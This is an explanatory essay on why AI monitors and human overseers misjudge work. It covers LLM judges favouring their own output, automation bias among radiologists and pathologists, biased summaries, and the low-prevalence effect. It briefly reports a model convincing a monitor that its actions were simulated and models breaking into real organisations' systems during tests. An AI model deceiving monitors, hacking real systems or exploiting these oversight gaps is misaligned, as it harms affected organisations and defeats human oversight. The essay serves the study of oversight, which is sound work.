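Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of actions with known verdicts. Those actions usually come from people or other models, so the test leaves out the condition that causes most of the bias, which is a monitor judging its own actions.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's repairs, the area under the curve was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the repairs as Sonnet's own. The scores of 0.89 and 0.92 came from a model rating repairs it had actually written. This comparison involves different monitors, but the researchers also had each model rate its own code and the other models' code, and the bias again appeared mostly when models rated their own code.

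A developer might find that blocking every repair rated below 7 catches nearly all the failures in the stored set. But once deployed, the same monitor could give its own failing repair an 8 and let it through.

### Preferring familiar text

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same work differently when the work appears to be its own. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour text it wrote over text by others, even when nothing in the prompt identifies the author. Moving the work to a fresh conversation can prevent self-attribution bias but not self-preference.

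Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured self-preference with pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared:

self-preference = share of its own better answers that the judge picks − share of the other model's better answers that it picks

"Better" here means that people preferred the answer. GPT-4 picked the answer people preferred 94.5% of the time when it was GPT-4's own, but only 42.5% of the time when it was the other answer, a difference of 52 percentage points.

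The judges didn't know who had written what, so the researchers looked for something in the text that could produce the bias. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity because it uses words the model is likely to choose. Most of the judges preferred low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, about equally whether or not the answer was their own. This suggests they favoured familiar text in general, and their own text was the most familiar. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found a similar preference when GPT-4 rated summaries. However, Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, so they didn't test this explanation on it.

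*Who Judges Matters* (2026) extends the idea to model families. On average, a judge assigned each token of text from its own family about twice the probability it assigned to tokens from other families. Accounting for this reduced the measured family preference by 61%. The paper notes that familiarity may not cause 61% of the preference, because the same underlying factor could make text both more predictable and better.

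### How much self-preference is just poor judgement?

A judge that can't answer a question may pick its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. To allow for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

excess self-preference = probability of picking its own wrong answer − probability of picking another model's wrong answer

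On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers with a probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers. When the researchers repeated four earlier experiments, making this comparison reduced the measured self-preference by about 90% on average.

Some bias remains under similar controls. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 judges whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs on 128 of the 337 tests they failed, or 38%. For programs by unrelated models, it did so 1.9% of the time on average. Stronger models' mistakes were harder to spot, which explains part of the gap. But on tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, GPT-5 was 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program as the other model's.

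A judge may be lenient toward its own work because it repeats a mistake, rather than because it favours itself. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem when writing a program, it may misunderstand it in the same way when checking the program. Recognising its own work could also matter. Nine open-weight judges were 1.9 times as lenient toward their own failures as toward others' when they identified the program as theirs, and stricter toward their own when they didn't. But causation could also run the other way, because a judge may be more inclined to claim a program that looks correct.

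Self-preference also differs between current models. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), three models rated the writing quality of 90 AI-written texts on a ten-point scale without being told who wrote them. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rated texts from their own families 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than their other ratings would predict. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated its family's texts 0.28 points lower.

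### Naming the author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then rate one another's selections. Without authorship labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. They take this as evidence against familiarity as the cause of self-preference, because each model had recognisable habits of selection. The result could also support familiarity, since the experiment removed the wording that makes a model's own text predictable to it.

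Labelling a selection "your own selection" instead of "another language model" still raised its score by 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, regardless of who had made it. That is about 7% of the scale, similar to the effect Khullar and colleagues found for explicit wording, which was half a point out of ten, or 5%. They considered theirs small because the conversation's structure had a much larger effect. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but slightly lowered those for feasibility.

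The author named in a filename can change the score a model gives a document. Popov gave the three current models four documents that he had written himself, changing only the author named in the filename. Average effects were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points out of ten, but some effects on individual documents were larger, and they went in both directions. Compared with naming a rival model, naming Claude raised the score Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave one document by 0.75 points and lowered the score it gave another by 0.56. An average effect near zero therefore doesn't mean that a label is harmless for a particular document.

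Judges also tend to favour work attributed to humans. All three models scored Popov's AI-written texts slightly higher when the filename named a person. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), swapping "human" and "AI" labels on literary passages shifted AI judges' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7. Those evaluators had to choose between passages, so even a slight preference could decide the result when two were similar in quality.

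### Identical arguments from different countries

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Germani and Spitale tested how a stated source affects models' judgements of political and social arguments. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics. All four then rated their agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions. One condition named no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person of unspecified nationality, a person from China, France or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models. This produced 192,000 ratings.

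Without a source, average agreement was generally above 90%, whichever model had written the statement. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models. DeepSeek, which is itself Chinese, had the largest drop, at 6.2 points across all topics. The drops were larger for politics and international relations:

| Model | Change in agreement when the author was "a person from China" |
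|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

DeepSeek gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when told that "a person" had written it and 0% when told the author was Chinese. It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when it was told the author was American, because the proposal didn't match the American system.

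Germani and Spitale argue that the models expect people to share their government's position and mark down statements that don't fit that expectation. If a statement is surprising from its supposed author, that is a reason to doubt the attribution or revise one's view of the author, but not to mark down the argument.

Labelling the author as an AI had much less effect. It lowered agreement by less than one point in three models and raised it slightly in o3-mini. Most models also agreed slightly less with a statement when told they had written it, so telling a model that it is the author doesn't reliably make it more lenient.

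### When authorship should count

An author's identity is useful evidence when the author has a known record and the judge can't fully check the work. Suppose 95% of one model's repairs work and 60% of another's do, so the prior odds that a repair works are 19 to 1 and 3 to 2. A monitor then notices something odd that is five times as likely in a faulty repair as in a working one. The odds that the repair works fall to 19 to 5 for the first model and 3 to 10 for the second, so the monitor can reasonably reach different verdicts on the same evidence. If it instead finds a failure that is 1,000 times as likely in a faulty repair, it should reject both repairs, because that evidence far outweighs either model's record.

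GPT-4's preference for its own answers in Wataoka and colleagues' test was partly justified, because people had preferred them about seven times as often as the alternatives. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) likewise found that much of stronger models' self-preference was for answers that were better. But models still favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they were bad at answering, so a model's good overall record is a poor guide to how well it judges its answers to those questions.

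Reasonable trust in an author also wouldn't produce the pattern Khullar and colleagues found. A model that trusts its own repairs should multiply the odds that each one works by the same factor. All its ratings would rise, but their order would stay the same, and so would the area under the curve. Ties among ratings bunched at the top of the scale could lower the area a little. But failing repairs gained more than working ones, which suggests the model also gave less weight to the evidence against its own bad work.

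## Do human overseers see what they expect, and does AI assistance help?

Notes, labels and authorship can all sway an AI judge, so a common safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, notes that this assumes people review effectively and consistently, which isn't always true. The best evidence on expert reviewers comes from medicine and forensics, where researchers can show experts the same image twice and change only what they are told about it.

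### Experts working without AI

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint examiners, who had an average of 17 years' experience, during their normal work. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year but didn't know when. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched when investigating the Madrid train bombing. Each pair actually came from a case in which that examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

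The examiners could take as long as they liked and were told to ignore the background information and judge only the prints. One again found a match, three now found a definite non-match, and one said there wasn't enough information to decide.

Examiners sometimes change their minds without any misleading story. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. If each of the five examiners given the misleading story had a 10% chance of changing their conclusion, the chance that four or more would do so is only about 1 in 2,200. The story probably mattered, but five people are too few to show how often such a story would change examiners' conclusions. It was also unusually strong, since anyone who believed it had excellent reason to think the prints didn't match.

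The examiners' job, though, was to report what the prints showed. If the story has already influenced an examiner's finding, a court that hears both will count the story twice. An expectation should matter more when the evidence is unclear, and in earlier experiments by the same group, emotional background information swayed students mainly when the prints were unclear and had little effect on obvious matches and non-matches.

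Expectations also affect what experts look for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small growths that can be cancerous. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty didn't report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it.

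The gorilla was dark, while nodules show up bright, so someone searching for nodules had good reason to ignore dark shapes. It also had no medical meaning, and each radiologist came across it only once. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found only five papers on this effect in radiology, though some of them used findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. (People also miss things they are looking for when those things are rare, which is a separate problem.)

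A weak expectation may have no effect. Nodules are about one and a half times as common in the right lung as in the left, which gives radiologists little reason to favour one side. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* found no evidence that their attention went to the right lung first.

### Accepting bad advice and missing what the aid missed

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid instead of checking the evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two errors that this bias can cause. A commission error is accepting wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

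*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested commission errors with 27 radiologists. They used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
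|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the radiologists never rated the mammograms unaided. Correct suggestions could have caused some of the gap by raising their scores. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

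*Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, cautions that the AI in Dratsch and colleagues' study was simulated, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice. The opening run of correct suggestions also gave the radiologists too high an opinion of it. A standard way to estimate a success rate from a short record is

chance that the next suggestion is right = (correct so far + 1) ÷ (total so far + 2)

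After ten correct suggestions out of ten, this gives 11 ÷ 12, or 92%. The true rate for the next 40 was 70%, so part of the problem was a reasonable expectation that was wrong for those cases.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured omission errors among mammogram readers using a commercial AI tool. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with the tool, which marked suspicious areas. The readers' median detection rate on 14 cancers that the tool missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

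The tool also raised false alarms on 14 mammograms without cancer, but readers correctly cleared a larger share of these with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). Similarly, false assurances did more harm than false alarms among Liu and Gao's AI code auditors. Unlike silence, an alarm gives the reviewer a particular place to check.

The readers may instead have simply become less willing to call women back for more tests, which would also have led them to catch fewer cancers and clear more healthy women. The study can't rule this out because it had no group that read the mammograms twice without the tool.

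Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on the cancers that the tool had missed, 0.44 times per second compared with 0.47 without the tool. This drop of about 6% was far smaller than the drop in detection. The readers may have looked at much the same things and judged them differently, although the fixation rate alone doesn't show where they looked.

The researchers also chose the cases so that the tool would often be wrong. It missed 14 cancers and correctly cleared 6 normal mammograms. In ordinary screening, most women don't have cancer, so a mammogram that the tool clears is usually normal, and readers who trusted the tool in the same way would usually be right. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers want makers of these tools to prioritize missing fewer cancers, but without adding prompts.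 Mammograms with four or more prompts took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none. It will be hard to miss fewer cancers without adding prompts by changing a tool's threshold, because flagging weaker signs normally produces more prompts.

AI tools can also direct attention to the right place. The Radiological Society of North America describes a study by Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the radiologists were more accurate overall and spent more time looking at areas that contained real lesions.

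### How much weight should an expert give the advice?

Rosbach and colleagues counted how often people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, after seeing an AI's answer. They asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. Some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the correct side of 25%.

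Participants made 560 estimates with AI advice. In 38 cases they went from a correct estimate to a wrong one that matched wrong advice, and in another 29 they went from a wrong estimate to a correct one that matched correct advice. The harmful changes were about 7% of all aided estimates, but the rate must have been higher among cases where the advice was wrong, because the 560 include all the cases where it was right. The AI may not have caused all of these changes, since estimates of this kind vary a lot and nobody repeated the task without it.

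A harmful flip doesn't always mean that someone trusted the advice too much. Suppose a reviewer answers yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time, an aid does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the aid is three times as likely to be right, so the reviewer should follow it. This produces these changes:

harmful flips = 75% × 10% = 7.5% of cases

helpful flips = 25% × 90% = 22.5% of cases

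Accuracy rises from 75% to 90%, even though the rate of harmful flips is about the same as the pathologists'. The pathologists, however, had fewer helpful flips than harmful ones, so following the advice across the 25% line didn't help overall. Their average error still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. This is possible because an estimate can get closer to the truth without crossing the line, and a small shift can cross it in the wrong direction.

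Half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. The limit didn't make harmful flips more common, with 19 in each half. Their average error was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but with so few cases, the difference could easily be chance.

In a further analysis of the same experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked at how far people moved toward the advice. A common measure is

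weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and the final answer is 30%, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, a weight of 0.5. People typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice. In the pathology experiment, according to a statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the person's own first estimate did. The AI's influence was slightly greater under time pressure.

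The researchers take this as evidence of anchoring bias, in which initial information influences a judgement too much. But if two estimates are equally precise and independent, the best answer is their average, so nearly equal influence alone isn't a sign of bias. A ten-second look also gives a less precise estimate, which is a good reason to rely more on the aid. To demonstrate bias, the researchers would have to show that people gave the AI more weight than its accuracy justified. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made many errors on the rest, so the right weight varied between images.

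Participants who were more experienced, or who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. An overseer's confidence in a verdict reached with an AI's help may therefore come partly from the AI.

### Doctors and language models

A language model can explain its advice, which may make its mistakes more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

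Doctors who could see the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who could see advice without planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the model, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that doctors would have done better on their own.

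Other trials found that doctors made too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes a trial on treatment decisions in which a model improved doctors' performance, but doctors with the model didn't outperform the model alone.

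In real clinics, the effect may be too small to detect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes written with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence that the doctors didn't simply copy what the chatbot wrote. But the trial included no planted errors, so it doesn't show how doctors would respond to convincing bad advice.

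### Why more information can make experts worse

The largest of these experiments found that experts gave AI predictions too little weight and still sometimes did worse with them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' judgements toward those predictions but didn't make the judgements more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

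The average combined helpful and harmful effects. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues explained this with a version of Bayes' rule that allows for mistakes:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

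A radiologist who weighed everything correctly would have b and d equal to 1. In the model that best fitted the data, d was close to 1 and b was lower, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. It can't make the advice harmful by itself, because a radiologist who adjusts an assessment too little still adjusts it in the right direction, and any decision that changes as a result should have changed.

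The harm comes from the radiologists' second mistake, which was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence. Their conclusions and the AI's overlap because both are based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, and a radiologist who examines an X-ray puts the odds at 4 to 1 that this patient has it. The AI usually gives a high probability for X-rays that look this suspicious, but this time it gives only 30%. That should lower the radiologist's odds, perhaps to 2 to 1. But 30% is well above the 10% average, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent of their own reading will count it as evidence for the disease, with a likelihood ratio of about 4 to 1, and raise the odds to 16 to 1. If the radiologist also gives the AI only half the proper weight (b = 0.5), the odds still rise, to 8 to 1.

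Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five senior radiologists because most of the diseases have no definitive test. They got similar results when they defined the right answer in several other ways.

This is consistent with the studies of automation bias, which mostly covered cases where the advice was wrong. Anyone who gives advice some weight will sometimes make mistakes by following it. To find out whether people give it too much weight overall, researchers also have to count the cases where following it would have helped. The type of advice may also matter. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw a single suggested rating from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, while those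 in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw probabilities, which show when the AI is unsure.

### Reading a summary before the record

Someone overseeing an AI agent may not have time to read the full record of what it did, so another model might summarise it first. If the summary makes the run sound routine, the overseer opens the record expecting to find nothing wrong.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how summaries differ from their sources. On average, the tone changed in 26.4% of cases, and 10.1% of summaries emphasized the beginning of the source more than later parts.

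An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), explains the measures. For tone, a model labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted the pairs with different labels. For emphasis, they split each source into thirds and calculated how similar the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as favouring the beginning if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. The sources were product reviews and news interviews.

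In that earlier version, most changes of tone were to or from neutral, and complete reversals were rare. A change of label also doesn't always mean the summary is misleading. In one example, a customer praises a tablet, complains about its storage, and says at the end they are returning it. GPT-3.5's summary mainly covers the complaints and the return. The label changed from neutral to negative, but a reader would get a fair idea of the customer's conclusion. The emphasis measure has a similar weakness, because the most important point may really be at the beginning.

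UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* also tested whether AI summaries affect decisions. Seventy people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes of tone, such as from negative to positive, so the 32-point difference is closer to a worst case than to a typical effect. The models were also small or old, and newer ones may summarise more faithfully.

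Each participant read either a summary or an original, not both, so the experiment shows what happens when people rely on a summary, but not whether reading the original afterwards would correct their impression. Dror and colleagues' fingerprint test comes closer to answering that. The examiners heard a one-sentence account and then had unlimited time with the prints, but most still changed their conclusion to fit the account or became unsure.

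A faithful summary can also mislead an overseer who then reads the record and counts routine steps the summary already covered as new evidence. Suppose the summary justifies odds of 50 to 1 that a run was harmless. An entry that favours misconduct by 100 to 1 should reverse that conclusion, but if double counting has already raised the odds to several hundred to 1, the overseer will still conclude that the run was harmless.

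### Do these results apply to people supervising AI agents?

None of these experiments involved people supervising AI agents. The results on experts come from medicine and forensics, and those on summaries come from people judging consumer products.

The results apply to overseeing AI agents only if the overseer receives a verdict or summary before reaching a conclusion and the evidence is unclear or slow to check. Both conditions seem likely when an agent has taken thousands of steps. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Checking a long record of an agent's actions is probably harder than looking at a mammogram again.

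The overseer also has to be able to spot the problem unaided. The breast screening readers caught 71% of the difficult cancers without the tool, so relying on it could make them miss cancers they would have caught alone. An overseer who can't follow the agent's code has little ability to spot problems in the first place. Deferring to a good monitor may then be sensible, but the person's approval adds almost nothing to the monitor's.

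Even a skilled overseer's approval adds less than it seems to if the overseer and the monitor both rely on the agent's account of what it did. The same overlap misled the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study, and it could be worse with agents because an agent's account, unlike an X-ray, can include an argument that nothing is wrong. Anthropic's monitor, for example, accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated, and a person who agreed after reading the same explanation wouldn't have provided an independent check.

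In other ways, overseers of agents may be better off than these experts. They can often run the program, query the database or ask for more records, while a radiologist usually has to judge the image as it is. But some of Brown and colleagues' AI judges had such tools and still deferred to the supposed expert.

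## Why does a usually correct expectation fail when misconduct is rare?

In most of the failures so far, a person or model ignored evidence or gave it too little weight. But a monitor can weigh the evidence correctly and still miss nearly all misconduct if misconduct is rare and the monitor reports only what is most likely.

### A run that is probably harmless

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 runs. A monitor that calls every run harmless is right 99.99% of the time and catches nothing. Now suppose a more careful monitor finds a deleted log in one run, and deleted logs are 1,000 times as common in runs with misconduct as in harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of misconduct are

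1/10,000 × 1,000 = 1/10

or a probability of about 9%.

Even after such strong evidence, the run is probably harmless because misconduct is so rare. Among a million runs, 100 involve misconduct. If half of those have a deleted log, and so does one harmless run in 2,000, the monitor will find about 50 deleted logs from misconduct and 500 from harmless runs. A monitor that flags a run only when misconduct is more likely than not will pass all 550, including the 50 with misconduct, even if its probabilities are correct.

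The fault is in the rule for reporting. If p is the probability of misconduct, staying silent costs p × the cost of a miss on average, and flagging the run costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore better when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by the cost of a miss gives

odds of misconduct > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

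A monitor should use "more likely than not" as its threshold only if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the monitor should flag any run where the odds of misconduct are above 1/100. The run with the deleted log has odds of 1/10, so the monitor should flag it even though it is probably harmless. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, not flagging this run does about 9.1 units on average, and flagging it does about 0.9.

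By the same rule, the evidence needed to justify a flag is the threshold divided by the prior odds. Here that is 1/100 ÷ 1/10,000, or 100 to 1. It would be 10,000 to 1 if a false flag were as bad as missed misconduct.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. Sending a run to another reader may take a few minutes, while stopping an agent in the middle of a customer's work could do real damage, so stopping the agent should require higher odds of misconduct.

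### How rare is misconduct?

The rule also needs a base rate, and Anthropic's searches of its own records show that choosing one is hard. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about 1 in 23,500.

The original search missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. It was in a set of test runs that had also had internet access. The search had apparently failed to pick out these runs, so judging the evidence in the other transcripts better wouldn't have revealed it.

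Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times rarer than in the July search. Both figures can be correct, because the July search covered tests in which models had instructions to break into something. But a monitor using the base rate from one group would badly misjudge how likely misconduct is in the other.

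The rate also depends on what counts as misconduct. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic considers these much less severe than the break-ins, but counting them would raise the rate.

With events this rare, even a very accurate reviewer can produce many false alarms. Suppose Claude had wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the transcripts it reviewed. People would have had 9,200 false alarms to check, or about 1,300 for each of the seven real runs. At 15 minutes each, that is 2,300 hours, or roughly 330 hours per real run. That much checking could be worthwhile to discover a break-in at a real company, but probably not to discover a form that a model shouldn't have submitted.

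The wider search gives some reassurance that there weren't many other break-ins. A search that caught each incident only half the time would find all four one time in 16. But Anthropic already knew about these four, and they all came from tests built by the same partner, so an unknown incident might be harder to find. The first scan would also tend to exclude misconduct that left no sign of internet access, such as an agent lying about its results.

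Misses can stay hidden for a long time. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. If the people running a monitor rarely learn what it missed, its record will look almost perfect.

### People also miss what is rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

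Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found the same pattern in 2007. They asked people to look for a tool, such as a hammer, among everyday objects. These are the results for the ten people who took the standard version of the test:

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% |

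Misses rose as false alarms fell, which suggests that people became less willing to say "yes" rather than less able to recognise a tool. Signal detection theory measures that ability as

sensitivity = z(share of targets found) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. With tools in half the pictures, the averages in the table give 1.28 + 2.46 = 3.74. With tools in 2% of them, they give 0.50 + 3.24, which is also 3.74. The match is closer than the data can really support, since each false alarm rate comes from only about four to seven errors.

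*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in a much larger body of work, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved toward "nothing there" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity changed by only 0.13, which could be due to chance. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. The paper found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

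This shift is partly sensible. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a searcher should need evidence that favours a target by only 1 to 1 when half of the pictures contain one, but by 99 to 1 when 1% do. The shift becomes a problem when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is with a weapon or a tumour. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the effect, so people can take this into account to some degree.

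Some evidence also comes from real hospitals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's normal work over nine months. The service's radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. They may also have been more careful in that session because they knew they were in a study. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 laboratory study that found no significant effect of rarity on how accurately readers detected disease.

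A reviewer may also be looking for many kinds of target, each much rarer than all of them combined. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They had also had less practice with the rarest items, so low expectation may not be the only cause. An overseer likewise has little expectation of an unusual kind of misconduct and little practice at spotting it.

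Feedback seems to strengthen the effect. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes shift the other way and start counting milder examples as the rare kind. People who review an agent's records usually get little feedback, so rarity may affect them less than laboratory results suggest.

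These experiments tested people, and an AI monitor may behave differently. If it judges each run in a fresh conversation, the many harmless runs it judged earlier can't affect what it expects, so its expectation would have to come from its training or instructions.

### Do people see less or demand more?

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) lists three possible causes: a perceptual bias against rare targets, ending the search too early, and pressing the wrong key.

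Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argued that rarity changes two thresholds, how much evidence people need before they call an item a target and how long they search before giving up. When 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search contained a target, people raised more false alarms and took much longer to decide that a bag was empty. When the share of bags with a target gradually rose and fell over 1,000 trials, both thresholds changed with it, but sensitivity didn't.

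Giving up early can't fully explain why people miss rare targets. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* compared still pictures with a continuous moving display, in which people responded only when they saw a target. With still pictures, people took 3.94 seconds to decide there was no target when targets were rare and 4.20 seconds when they were more common. The moving display had no separate search to abandon, yet people still missed a larger share of targets when they were rare.

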